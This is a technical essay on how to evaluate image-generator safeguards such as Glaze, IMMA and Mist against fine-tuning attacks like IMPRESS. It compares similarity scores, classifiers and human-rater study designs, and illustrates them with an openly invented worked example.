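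Genre shift also distinguishes poorly between safeguards with high scores. If CLIP chose three of the 40 genres at random, it would miss the correct one 92.5% of the time. So a safeguard that removed every sign of the artist's genre could score about the same as one that also ruined the image.

Shan and colleagues generated 100 imitations per prompt from a model trained on protected art and used CLIP to pick out any in the artist's genre. CLIP picked at least one image in 4.3% of cases. These images tended to be of low quality, and more than 94% of the artists still rated the protection as successful for them, so it would have been wrong to count them as successful attacks.

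### The dispute over IMPRESS

In 2023, Bochuan Cao and five colleagues presented IMPRESS, a method intended to undo Glaze's protection of artworks. Their evaluation relied on automatic measures, including CLIP genre accuracy, which is the share of imitations that CLIP assigns to the artist's genre. This measure is the counterpart of genre shift, so a high value favours the attack.

Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, argued that this measure overstates the attack's success. They pointed out that attempts to remove Glaze often damage the artwork, and that CLIP will still classify a very poor cubist painting as cubist, even though an artist would not accept it as a successful imitation. They stopped using CLIP to measure success when they released Glaze 1.1 in October 2023.

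Glaze's developers had an interest in rejecting this measure, because doing so makes their tool look more robust. Earlier that year, they had cited CLIP scores as evidence that Glaze worked. However, their objection predates IMPRESS. They had already warned about low image quality in the original Glaze paper and, for that reason, used artists' ratings when they tested countermeasures.

The reply contains little evidence about the measure. It shows imitations of two contemporary and two historical artists, made after IMPRESS had processed the protected works, and points out visible defects. It includes no ratings, so it shows that poor imitations can occur but not how often they pass the CLIP test.

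Cao and colleagues also have a reasonable case. They judged IMPRESS, their attack on Glaze, by essentially the same measure that Glaze's developers had used to show that Glaze worked, which made the results easier to compare. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) later tested related methods with human raters and described the main idea of IMPRESS as sound in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*. Their results also weaken another objection to IMPRESS, that it works less well for contemporary artists than for famous ones whose styles the generator has already learned, because their most effective attack worked about equally well for both groups.

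Hönig and colleagues nevertheless agreed with Glaze's developers that CLIP was unreliable for judging imitations, and used only human ratings. The developers can therefore be right about CLIP even if they underestimated the attack.

Damage to an image can mislead genre accuracy and CLIP-I in opposite directions, because a genre label depends only on which genre name fits best, while CLIP-I depends on the value of a cosine. Suppose an imitation has a cosine of 0.26 with "cubism" and 0.22 with the next genre, and damage lowers these to 0.21 and 0.18. The image keeps its label even though its cosine with "cubism" has fallen by 19%, so genre accuracy could record a false breach. If its cosine with the reference paintings falls too, CLIP-I will wrongly count the damage as protection.

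### Separate questions about style and quality

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze, Anti-DreamBooth and Mist, another protective perturbation tool. Each comparison paired an imitation made from protected art with one made from the artist's unprotected art. Raters also saw a gallery of the artist's original works. They judged which image had the higher quality, considering noise, defects, detail and fit to the prompt, and which better matched the artist's style, ignoring quality.

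With ten prompts per artist and five raters per comparison, the attack's success rate for one artist is

$$s=\frac{1}{10\cdot 5}\sum_{p=1}^{10}\sum_{a=1}^{5}\mathbf 1\big[\text{rater } a \text{ prefers the imitation from protected art for prompt } p\big]$$

A rate of 50% means raters could not distinguish the two kinds of imitation, and a rate near 0% means protection consistently made the result worse. Hönig and colleagues concluded that none of the three tools reliably protected artists against attackers who tried to get around them.

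It is better to ask people about quality and style separately, because a safeguard can damage an imitation without removing the style, for example by adding speckle to drawings that are still recognisably the illustrator's. If researchers ask only which imitation is better, most people may choose the clean drawing made from unprotected art, and the researchers cannot tell whether the style has survived in the other. Separate answers could show that the imitation made from protected art is worse in quality but equal in style, so the illustrator would know that her protection depends on the speckle.

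The questions about style and quality gave very similar results in every scenario, and the main results average them. The tools may have affected style and quality together, or the raters may have found it hard to ignore quality when they judged style. In the second case, asking both questions added less information than it seems.

In a pilot with the two questions alone, the answers were barely better than chance. Hönig and colleagues then added a training session and four preliminary questions about noise, defects, detail and fit to the prompt. To catch careless answers, they also included control pairs with an obvious answer. In the quality controls, one image had added noise, and in the style controls, one had lost the artist's style and looked like a photograph. They kept only raters who answered at least 80% of the controls correctly.

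These controls show that the raters noticed large differences, but not that they could separate style from quality. Asking the style question about the noisy control pairs would test this directly. The two images in each pair have the same style, so raters who ignored quality would choose each about half the time.

An attack can reach a 50% success rate without capturing the artist's style, because both imitations might be poor. Hönig and colleagues therefore ran another study in which raters judged how well imitations from unprotected art matched each artist's style. These imitations succeeded in over 70% of cases. In the rest, a 50% success rate could mean only that protection had not made a failed imitation any worse.

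The choice of attack can also inflate the rate. Hönig and colleagues report a combined result that uses, for each prompt, whichever of four attacks the raters liked best. This represents an attacker who tries several methods, but it also selects for lucky ratings. If every rater tossed a coin, the best of the four attacks would win 72% of its five votes on average. If each attack had only a 40% chance of winning any one vote, the best would still average 62%. So a combined result above 50% does not show that the attacks beat imitation from unprotected art. Selecting the best image with one group of raters and evaluating it with another would be fairer. The conclusion about the three tools does not depend on the combined result alone, because Hönig and colleagues also report each attack separately.

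### A unanimous vote and two negative scores

The user study of IMMA also compared images made with and without the safeguard, but it combined quality and resemblance in one question. Zheng and Yeh asked 30 people to choose the image that was more similar to four reference images in content and quality. All 30 chose the images made without IMMA, for both re-learned artistic styles and personal objects.

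The similarity gap ratio (SGR) was less consistent. With DreamBooth as the attack, it was negative for two of the ten objects and places:

| SGR (%) | Chair, CLIP-I | Chair, DINO | Lighthouse, CLIP-I | Lighthouse, DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | 8.55 | 40.19 | 7.82 | 36.33 |
| DreamBooth | −8.60 | −14.67 | −1.19 | −7.41 |
| DreamBooth with low-rank adaptation | 0.25 | 8.94 | 7.67 | 48.36 |

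The paper's supplement explains the negative SGR values. Zheng and Yeh inspected the images and found that DreamBooth had failed to learn either the chair or the lighthouse even without IMMA. The SGR therefore compared two models that had both failed to produce the target, and its negative values do not show that fine-tuning breached IMMA's protection.

It is unclear whether the scores conflict with the unanimous vote, because Zheng and Yeh do not specify which attack produced the images in the user study or how they chose each pair. If the images of the chair and the lighthouse came from Textual Inversion, the vote and the scores agree, because both SGRs are positive. If they came from DreamBooth, people preferred the unprotected images while the average similarity was higher for the immunized model. Both results could still be correct, because the participants saw only one pair per object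 and the SGR describes an average. The participants may also have chosen the unprotected image for its quality.

Failed attacks also distort the overall result. Across the ten objects and places, the average SGR for DreamBooth is 2.3% by CLIP-I and 12.0% by DINO. Without the chair and the lighthouse, the averages rise to 4.1% and 17.7%. But removing only the cases that count against the safeguard would be unfair. Before looking at any result with the safeguard, a tester should check whether the attack works on the unprotected model for each object and place, and exclude those on which it fails.

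The unanimous vote is good evidence that IMMA made the images worse, but it does not measure how much worse. If one imitation of the illustrator's work were slightly cleaner than another, all 30 participants might choose it, even if her readers would accept both and the safeguard had therefore failed to withhold her style. It would have been more useful to ask participants whether each image showed the target concept.

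When Zheng and Yeh used the same design to test Mist, a majority preferred the unprotected version for only seven of the ten objects and places. This makes it less likely that the design forced the unanimous result for IMMA, though the choice of images could still have contributed.

### CopyrightMeter's scores and user study

*COPYRIGHTMETER* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) evaluates 17 safeguards and 16 attacks. It uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 throughout because earlier papers had tested safeguards on different versions of the model. The attacks include IMPRESS, and Changjiang Li and Ting Wang co-wrote both *COPYRIGHTMETER* and the IMPRESS paper.

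Xu and colleagues tested protective perturbations by imitating artworks and objects with DreamBooth and comparing the results with the originals. Mist had the largest effect. It lowered the average CLIP-I from about 0.70 to 0.55 (an SGR of 21%) and CLIP-T from 0.30 to 0.23, and raised the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from about 150 to 400. The imitations had obvious, unusual textures, so the lower CLIP-I may reflect damage as well as a change of style. This supports the earlier point that defects can affect CLIP-I without changing an image's genre label.

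CLIP-T changed less, particularly on images of objects. Mist lowered it only from 0.30 to 0.28 there, and the other perturbations barely changed it. Xu and colleagues suggest that minor defects don't affect CLIP-T, and that it falls only when severe distortion obscures the object. For example, a plush fox covered in faint speckle might still match the prompt "a plush fox" almost perfectly.

Xu and colleagues then ran a user study to check whether the automatic measures agreed with human perception. They asked about visual quality and style, and used Hönig and colleagues' success rate, where 50% again means a perfect imitation. The success rate rose after attacks meant to remove the perturbation. For every perturbation except Glaze, the automatic measures had moved in the same direction, with FID falling and CLIP-I and CLIP-T rising.

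This agreement about direction is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much of the target concept the attackers recovered. Average success rates stayed below 50%, so the attacked images were generally still worse than imitations from unprotected art. But the average includes weak attacks, and an attacker who can choose the best method may do better.

The difference between Glaze's human ratings and its CLIP scores is poor evidence against either measure, because they come from different papers and different images. In Xu and colleagues' CopyrightMeter tests, Glaze raised FID only from 206 to 212 on artworks and barely lowered CLIP-I and CLIP-T, while more than 93% of artists in Shan and colleagues' main tests rated it as successful. Xu and colleagues used their own implementation of Glaze and suggest that the fine-tuning method partly explains its weak result. Hönig and colleagues reached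 the opposite conclusion from theirs about which of two common fine-tuning setups Glaze resists better.

CopyrightMeter also reports conflicting measurements of how visible the perturbation itself is. Images protected by PhotoGuard, another such tool, looked stretched and had an FID above 180, which suggests a large change, even though their average LPIPS distance from the originals was low, at about 0.095.

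Surveys can help show how much image distortion, as measured by LPIPS distance, people will accept. Shan and colleagues used LPIPS to limit the change that Glaze makes, and asked 1,156 artists whether they would post the altered works on their own websites. With a limit of 0.05, more than 92% were willing or very willing. At 0.2, the changes were clearly visible, but 32.8% still accepted them. These results apply only to Glaze's kind of distortion, and PhotoGuard's stretching might be less acceptable at the same distance. A similar survey could relate CLIP-I or DINO scores for one target concept to the share of people who recognise it.

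### How the design of a study affects its verdict

The three studies with the most detailed designs differ in almost every choice that could affect the answer:

| Study | Raters | Images shown | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | Mainly professional artists, at least 10 per attempt | Four imitations and four original works | How successful was the protection? |
| Hönig and colleagues | Crowd workers, 5 per comparison | Imitations from protected and unprotected art, with original works | Which has higher quality? Which fits the style better? |
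| Zheng and Yeh | 30 participants | Images with and without IMMA, with four references | Which is better in similarity and quality together? |

Artists are likely to notice differences that other people miss, but they may also want the protection to work. Shan and colleagues recruited through artists' professional and social networks, and over 88% of their participants wanted to use Glaze. Still, fewer than 5% rated the protection as successful when Stable Diffusion had trained on unprotected art, so they were not simply approving everything.

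Hönig and colleagues would also have preferred to recruit artists, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that might expose weaknesses in the tools, so the researchers used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In their reply about IMPRESS, Shan and colleagues object that such workers often lack the expertise to judge an imitation. Hönig and colleagues answer that people without artistic training may be the customers for one. Both points are fair, since an artist may want to know whether an imitation would fool other artists and whether it would cost her a commission. A study could show both groups the same images and report their answers separately.

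The choice of reference images can bias human ratings as well as similarity scores. In IMMA's style tests, Stable Diffusion 1.4 had generated the four reference images using the artist's name, so participants judged resemblance to the generator's version of the artist's style. The other two studies showed participants original artworks.

Researchers also have to avoid choosing only striking examples. Hönig and colleagues used the same ten prompts for every artist and safeguard, and generated the images from random seeds. They had removed prompts that Stable Diffusion 2.1 could not draw properly, so that its ordinary mistakes would not affect the ratings. This also excluded difficult subjects on which a safeguard might perform differently.

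A large number of raters cannot make up for a small number of images. Suppose a study shows $n$ images to $k$ raters each. If $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between images and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between raters of the same image, and all errors are independent, the variance of the average rating is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}$$

If the variance between images and the variance between ratings of the same image are both 1, the average of 30 ratings of a single image has a variance of 1.03. The average of three ratings each of ten images has a variance of only 0.13, although both designs collect 30 ratings. In the IMMA study, 30 people agreed about each pair, which is convincing evidence about the images they saw but much weaker evidence about other images the same model could generate.

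The study by Hönig and colleagues covers more images. It tests 15 combinations of safeguard and attack on ten artists, with ten prompts per artist, for a total of 1,500 pairs. But the success rate for one artist and one combination is based on only 50 votes per question. If the votes were independent and the true rate were 50%, the observed rate would have a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a result of 40% could easily occur by chance. Votes on the same images are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The averages over ten artists are more reliable.

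What a success rate means depends on how the question to raters is worded. Hönig and colleagues consider it easier to say which of two imitations is better than to judge one alone. They also point out that the Glaze survey could count an imitation as successfully protected when the generator would have failed to copy the style anyway. Asking raters to compare it with an unprotected imitation avoids this problem, but cannot show whether the worse image still has the artist's style.

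Results from the two designs are therefore hard to compare, although Hönig and colleagues made a rough conversion. In the Glaze survey, imitation failed in about 4% of cases without protection and succeeded in about 6% with it. A rater who always prefers a successful imitation to a failed one could choose the protected version only in these two groups of cases, so the attack's success rate should be at most their sum, 10%. Hönig and colleagues measured a higher rate for Glaze even without an attempt to get around it, and think the fine-tuning setup is the likely cause. The conversion also counts an imitation as successful if artists rated the protection only "somewhat successful", the middle answer on the scale, so the artists may have found some of the imitations in the 6% unconvincing.

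## When a low score is evidence of resistance

Suppose an attacker fine-tunes a protected model on photographs of the toymaker's fox, and the resulting images have a low DINO score. The safeguard may have kept the model from learning the fox. But it may also have damaged the whole model, or slowed the learning so that only a longer attack would succeed. Or the attack may have been so weak that it would have failed without any safeguard. A low score fits all of these explanations, so a tester needs other measurements to choose between them:

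| Explanation | What else the tester should find |
|---|---|
| The model did not learn the target concept | It learns other concepts well, and its score on the target stays near the floor in longer and different attacks |
| The safeguard damaged the model | It also produces poor images of unrelated concepts, or cannot learn them |
| The safeguard only delayed learning | The score climbs towards the unprotected model's as training continues |
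| The attacker was weak | The unprotected model also scores low, or another attack succeeds on the protected one |

A low score can reflect both resistance to the attack and wider damage to the model. In the Van Gogh test by Abdalla and colleagues, a model immunized with IMMA produced noise throughout the attack, but they also found that IMMA impaired the model on harmless concepts. The safeguard did resist that attack, because the attacker didn't get the style. But a model that has trouble learning anything will also have trouble learning Van Gogh's style, and that is much less useful than resistance limited to the target concept.

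### Similarity scores and classifier results for IMMA

Zheng and Yeh attacked the models from which ESD had erased one of ten objects, with and without IMMA. They measured the results with similarity scores and the ImageNet classifier, so we can compare the two measures. They ran the classifier on 500 images from each attacked model, and accuracy in the table is the share it assigned to the target object.

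| Object | Accuracy without IMMA (%) | Accuracy with IMMA (%) | SGR, CLIP-I (%) | SGR, DINO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 2.0 | 0.2 | 3.66 | 12.16 |
| Garbage truck | 40.8 | 7.6 | 5.18 | 20.00 |
| Gas pump | 63.4 | 0.0 | 19.72 | 31.31 |
| Chain saw | 15.2 | 0.8 | 8.72 | 50.86 |
| English springer | 15.6 | 0.8 | 15.08 | 68.85 |
| Golf ball | 22.4 | 0.0 | 10.67 | 58.09 |
| Church | 73.4 | 11.8 | 12.51 | 14.33 |
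| French horn | 80.2 | 0.4 | 8.11 | 30.25 |
| Parachute | 91.0 | 0.0 | 19.34 | 68.56 |
| Tench | 50.8 | 0.4 | 11.07 | 61.84 |
| Average | 45.5 | 2.2 | 11.41 | 41.62 |

The accuracies and the similarity gap ratios (SGR) can be compared only approximately, because they may come from different points in the attack. Zheng and Yeh link the rise in accuracy to three epochs, or passes over the training images. They describe the attack as lasting 20 epochs and do not say which epoch the SGRs come from.

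For the French horn, the classifier recognised a horn in 401 of 500 images without IMMA and in only two with it, yet CLIP-I fell by just 8.11%. CLIP-I may have a high floor, in which case even complete success would give a small ratio. The classifier may also exaggerate the change, because ImageNet has separate categories for cornets and trombones, and a model that still drew some other brass instrument could have an accuracy near zero. Neither figure shows whether the images contained other instruments, unrelated objects or noise, but a person could tell by looking at them.

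The cassette player shows the opposite problem. Its DINO ratio of 12.16% suggests modest protection, but the classifier recognised only 2% of the images even without IMMA. If that figure is accurate, the attack failed on both models and the ratio compares two failed attacks, but the classifier may simply be bad at recognising cassette players. Running it on real photographs and on images from the model before erasure would show which explanation is correct.

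The English springer, a breed of spaniel, has the highest DINO ratio, 68.85%, but the classifier recognised it in only 15.6% of images generated without IMMA. ImageNet contains many dog breeds, so the attacked model may have drawn good spaniels that the classifier assigned to another breed. In that case, IMMA may have prevented more than the accuracy suggests. If the attacked model drew poor dogs, the high ratio means that IMMA made its images look even less like springers.

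The two kinds of measurement partly agree. If we apply the SGR formula to accuracy, protection is weakest for the garbage truck (81%) and the church (84%), and both also have low DINO ratios. Over all ten objects, the rank correlation between this accuracy ratio and the SGR is about 0.56 for CLIP-I and 0.57 for DINO. With only ten objects, a correlation of this size could be due to chance.

### Damage to other objects

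Zheng and Yeh also used the classifier to check the nine objects that each model was supposed to keep. The fall in average accuracy from 70.6% to 49.3% conceals large differences between targets:

| Target | Accuracy left on the target (%) | Accuracy left on other objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| French horn | 0.5 | 89 |
| Church | 16 | 85 |
| Parachute | 0 | 75 |
| Garbage truck | 19 | 40 |

Each figure is the accuracy with IMMA as a percentage of the accuracy without it. If IMMA had damaged the model in general, accuracy on the target and on the other objects would have fallen by about the same proportion. The French horn results are far from this pattern, which is good evidence that IMMA mainly affected the target.

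The garbage truck result is less convincing. If general damage had reduced its accuracy by the same proportion as that of the other objects, it would have fallen from 40.8% to about 16%. It actually fell to 7.6%, so general damage could account for nearly three quarters of the drop. By the same calculation, general damage could account for only about a ninth of the drop for the French horn.

This calculation assumes that damage affects all objects equally. It also combines two conditions, because Zheng and Yeh seem to have measured the other objects without an attack and the target after one. A better control would be to fine-tune both models on a harmless object and compare how well they learn it.

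Abdalla and colleagues ran such a control in their tests on sexual content. They fine-tuned each model on a harmless concept and, separately, on explicit images, and compared the results after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps. A model protected by ESD alone learned both. IMMA blocked the explicit content but spoiled the harmless images, and IMMA combined with ESD failed at both tasks. Their own method, GIFT, blocked the explicit content and still learned the harmless concept.

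Abdalla and colleagues also trained the GIFT-immunized model for 1,000 more steps on ordinary scenes such as a barn and mountains. This improved its harmless images, which is consistent with GIFT having done some general damage. If that damage had also blocked the explicit content, repairing it should have weakened the protection, but they report that the model became more resistant. They leave the reason for future work, and their evidence is example images, but the result counts against general damage as the explanation of GIFT's resistance.

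### Delayed learning

A safeguard that merely slows learning can have a high SGR at one checkpoint and almost none later. Suppose that similarity rises from a floor $f$ towards a ceiling $c$ according to

$$s(t)=f+(c-f)\left(1-e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

where $t$ is the number of training steps and $\tau$ determines how slowly the model learns. Let $f$ be 0.2 and $c$ be 0.6 for both models, with $\tau=100$ for the unprotected model and $\tau=500$ for the protected one. After 200 steps the similarities are 0.55 and 0.33, which gives an SGR of 39%. After 1,500 steps they are 0.60 and 0.58, and the SGR is 3%.

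In this example, the protected model always needs five times as many steps to reach a given similarity. That factor describes the safeguard better than the SGR at any one checkpoint, and it makes the safeguard's practical value easier to judge. DreamBooth took Ruiz and colleagues about five minutes, so a fivefold delay would add about 20 minutes for an attacker with similar equipment.

Real learning curves are less regular. With GIFT, for example, the near-copies of Van Gogh appeared only after about step 600, so a test that ended at step 500 would have missed them. In such a case, a tester should report when each model first produced the target concept and what kind of images it produced.

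### What classifiers and detectors add

A classifier or detector labels each image, so its results are easier to interpret than a cosine similarity. An accuracy of zero means it detected the concept in none of the images, while a CLIP-I of 0.7 has no such direct meaning. But the labels depend on a threshold and on the detector's list of categories.

The nudity tests show how much these choices can vary. Zheng and Yeh used a threshold of 0.05 for NudeNet's detection score. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, used 0.45 but counted exposed feet, bellies and armpits as nudity. A doubtful detection could therefore count as a failure in the first test, and a picture of a swimmer could count as one in the second. The two papers' rates are not comparable, even though both use NudeNet.

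In the test by Zheng and Yeh, NudeNet found about 60% less nudity in images from the attacked model without IMMA than in images from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, and about 80% less with IMMA. IMMA roughly halved what the attack recovered. But the attack recovered at most about 40% of the original level without IMMA, so the result does not show how well IMMA would resist a more effective attack.

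Li, Liu and colleagues compared their own erasure method, CeFlune, with 15 others on six concepts, including nudity, Van Gogh's style and a parachute. They combined detectors with CLIP-T (here, the cosine multiplied by 100) on ordinary captions. The table shows averages over the six concepts for some of the methods.

| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Images without a detected target (%) | CLIP-T on ordinary captions |
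|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.2 | 25.75 |
| ESD | 86.0 | 24.99 |
| STEREO | 96.3 | 24.74 |
| CeFlune | 96.8 | 24.57 |
| SAeUron | 100.0 | 14.07 |

SAeUron was the only method with a perfect average on the detectors, but its images had largely stopped matching ordinary captions, which suggests that it had damaged the model. Li, Liu and colleagues had an interest in their rivals' failures, and unsuitable settings might explain SAeUron's result. Either way, detector scores alone cannot show whether a model has lost one concept or most of them.

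Averaging scores can hide the same problem. After CeFlune erased the parachute, no detector found one, but CLIP-T on ordinary captions fell to 19.58. CLIP-T stayed above 25 for the other five concepts, so the average of 24.57 looks harmless.

The row for the original model shows why detectors need a baseline too. The researchers kept only prompts for which a detector found the concept in all five trial images, but the detector still missed the concept in 14% of new images, and in 32% for the tench, a fish. Selection may explain part of this, because a prompt that works 80% of the time has a 33% chance of passing five trials in a row. If the detector misses the tench in 40% of an erased model's images, that model has therefore barely changed from the original.

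A detector's false positive can also be mistaken for a breach. Li, Liu and colleagues warn that an attack may succeed only in fooling the detector, so they also check whether the image fits the prompt. The risk grows when an attacker gets many attempts. Their own attack, which searches for inputs that bring back an erased concept without fine-tuning, produces 30 candidate images per prompt and gives priority to those in which the concept is detected. If a detector wrongly reported the concept in 2% of images, and its errors were independent, the probability of at least one false detection in 30 images would be $1-0.98^{30}$, or about 45%.

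Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms but increases misses. In EraseEval, Fuchi and Takagi count an erasure as failed only if both a captioning model and a separate detector find the concept. Suppose that each misses the concept in 10% of the images that contain it and wrongly reports it in 5% of the others, with independent errors. Requiring both detections would miss the concept in 19% of the images that contain it and raise a false alarm in 0.25% of the others. If one detection were enough, those rates would be 1% and almost 10%. Requiring both makes the test less likely to fail a good method, but accepting either is safer when the main worry is passing a method that doesn't work.

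A test is also uninformative if the concept is too easy to erase. Fuchi and Takagi found that all 11 methods they tested erased the tench, gas pump and golf ball about equally well, but many had trouble with cats, dogs and frogs. The three easy objects belong to Imagenette, the small collection that also supplied all ten objects in the IMMA test. Not everything in Imagenette is easy to erase, though. In tests by Li, Liu and colleagues, the share of images without a detected church ranged from 23% to 100% across methods. Fuchi and Takagi's results also concern erasure without fine-tuning, so a concept that is easy to erase may still be hard to keep erased.

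### Attackers the defence did not expect

Researchers often test immunization against nearly the same attack they simulated during immunization. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li and colleagues kept the target concepts but varied the attacker's set-up, and found that protection often fell sharply. One change reduced the mean SGR of MIMA, which immunizes a model against several concepts at once, from 20.77% to −5.30%.

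It is safer to conclude from the negative mean that the measured protection had disappeared than that MIMA helps such an attacker, because the SGR was within two standard deviations of zero for three of the four groups of artists. The original 20.77% may still correctly measure resistance to the original attack, but a developer who releases the weights cannot choose which attack people will use.

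Even when Li and colleagues immunized models with IMMA and CLAMP against one of the altered attacks, the SGR under that attack stayed below its original level for all five artists. They recommend that researchers state which parts of the attack they held fixed, vary these one at a time, and then combine the variations.

When researchers test several attacks, the appropriate measure of resistance is the success rate of the strongest one, because an attacker would choose it. If a safeguard lets four attacks succeed 5% of the time and a fifth 80% of the time, the average of 20% understates the risk. In their study of erasure, Li, Liu and colleagues define resistance by the most successful attack, but they summarise CeFlune's advantage by its average over five attacks.

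### Which of the two scores moved

An SGR can fall because the protected model's images become more like the target or because the unprotected model's images become less like it. If the unprotected model's similarity $A$ is 0.60 and the protected model's similarity $I$ is 0.45, the SGR, $1-I/A$, is 25%. If a new attack raises $I$ to 0.54 with $A$ unchanged, the SGR falls to 10% because the attacker has overcome much of the protection. The SGR also falls to 10% if the new attack leaves $I$ at 0.45 and lowers $A$ to 0.50, but then the attack is just worse on the unprotected model, and the protected model is no closer to the target than before.

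A high SGR is ambiguous in the same way. A safeguard can look better in a second experiment because the unprotected model learned the concept more thoroughly, even if the protected model produced the same images. Readers need the values of $A$ and $I$ to tell these cases apart.

Li and colleagues provide this information for MIMA. When the mean SGR fell to −5.30%, the immunized model's similarity rose by an average of about 0.12 across the four groups, while the unprotected model's fell by about 0.03. The immunized model therefore accounted for roughly four fifths of the change.

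### What to report

The following invented results for the toymaker's fox show how to use absolute scores, reference points and a second kind of judge together. The floor is the score for other plush foxes, and the ceiling is the score for real photographs of the toymaker's fox. A plush rabbit is the harmless concept, with its own floor and ceiling. U is the unprotected model and P the protected one, after 500 and 2,500 fine-tuning steps.

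| | Floor | U, 500 | P, 500 | U, 2,500 | P, 2,500 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO score, fox | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| CLIP-I, fox | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Vision-language model finds ear and badge (%) | 1 | 70 | 5 | 72 | 41 | 98 |
| People recognise the fox (%) | 2 | 75 | 4 | 76 | 45 | 99 |
| DINO score, rabbit | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

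The attack works on the unprotected model, since its scores are well above the floor and most people recognise the fox. The protected model learns the rabbit almost as well as the unprotected one, which is evidence against general damage. After 500 steps it has hardly learned the fox by any measure. After 2,500 steps, people recognise the fox in nearly half its images, so the safeguard has mainly delayed the attack.

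The SGRs alone would be much harder to interpret. At 500 steps, they are 33% by DINO and 9% by CLIP-I. Their average, 21%, describes neither metric, so researchers should report the two separately. Subtracting the floors gives 85% by DINO and 78% by CLIP-I, which fits the human ratings better.

Researchers should repeat the whole attack with different random seeds, because generating more images from one fine-tuned model does not show how much results vary between training runs. With few repetitions, even a moderate spread leaves the average score uncertain. If the standard deviation of 2.55 points that Li and colleagues report for IMMA on Van Gogh came from three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the mean would extend about 6.3 points either way.

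The number of images limits what a result of zero can show. If none of $n$ independent images contains the target, the highest rate $p$ that is still compatible with this at the 95% level satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05$$

For the 500 images in each of IMMA's classifier tests, $p$ is 0.6%, compared with 45% for five images. Fuchi and Takagi generated five images per prompt with a single seed, partly because of cost, and acknowledge that more images would make their scores more reliable.

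People cannot rate every image at every checkpoint, but they can rate a random sample to estimate how often an attack succeeds. They should also rate the images with the highest similarity scores and those on which the scores and the second judge disagree. For example, if an image has a DINO similarity of 0.70 but the vision-language model detects no badge, a person can check whether the badge is missing. The tester should report these extra ratings separately, because including them in the random sample would distort its success rate.
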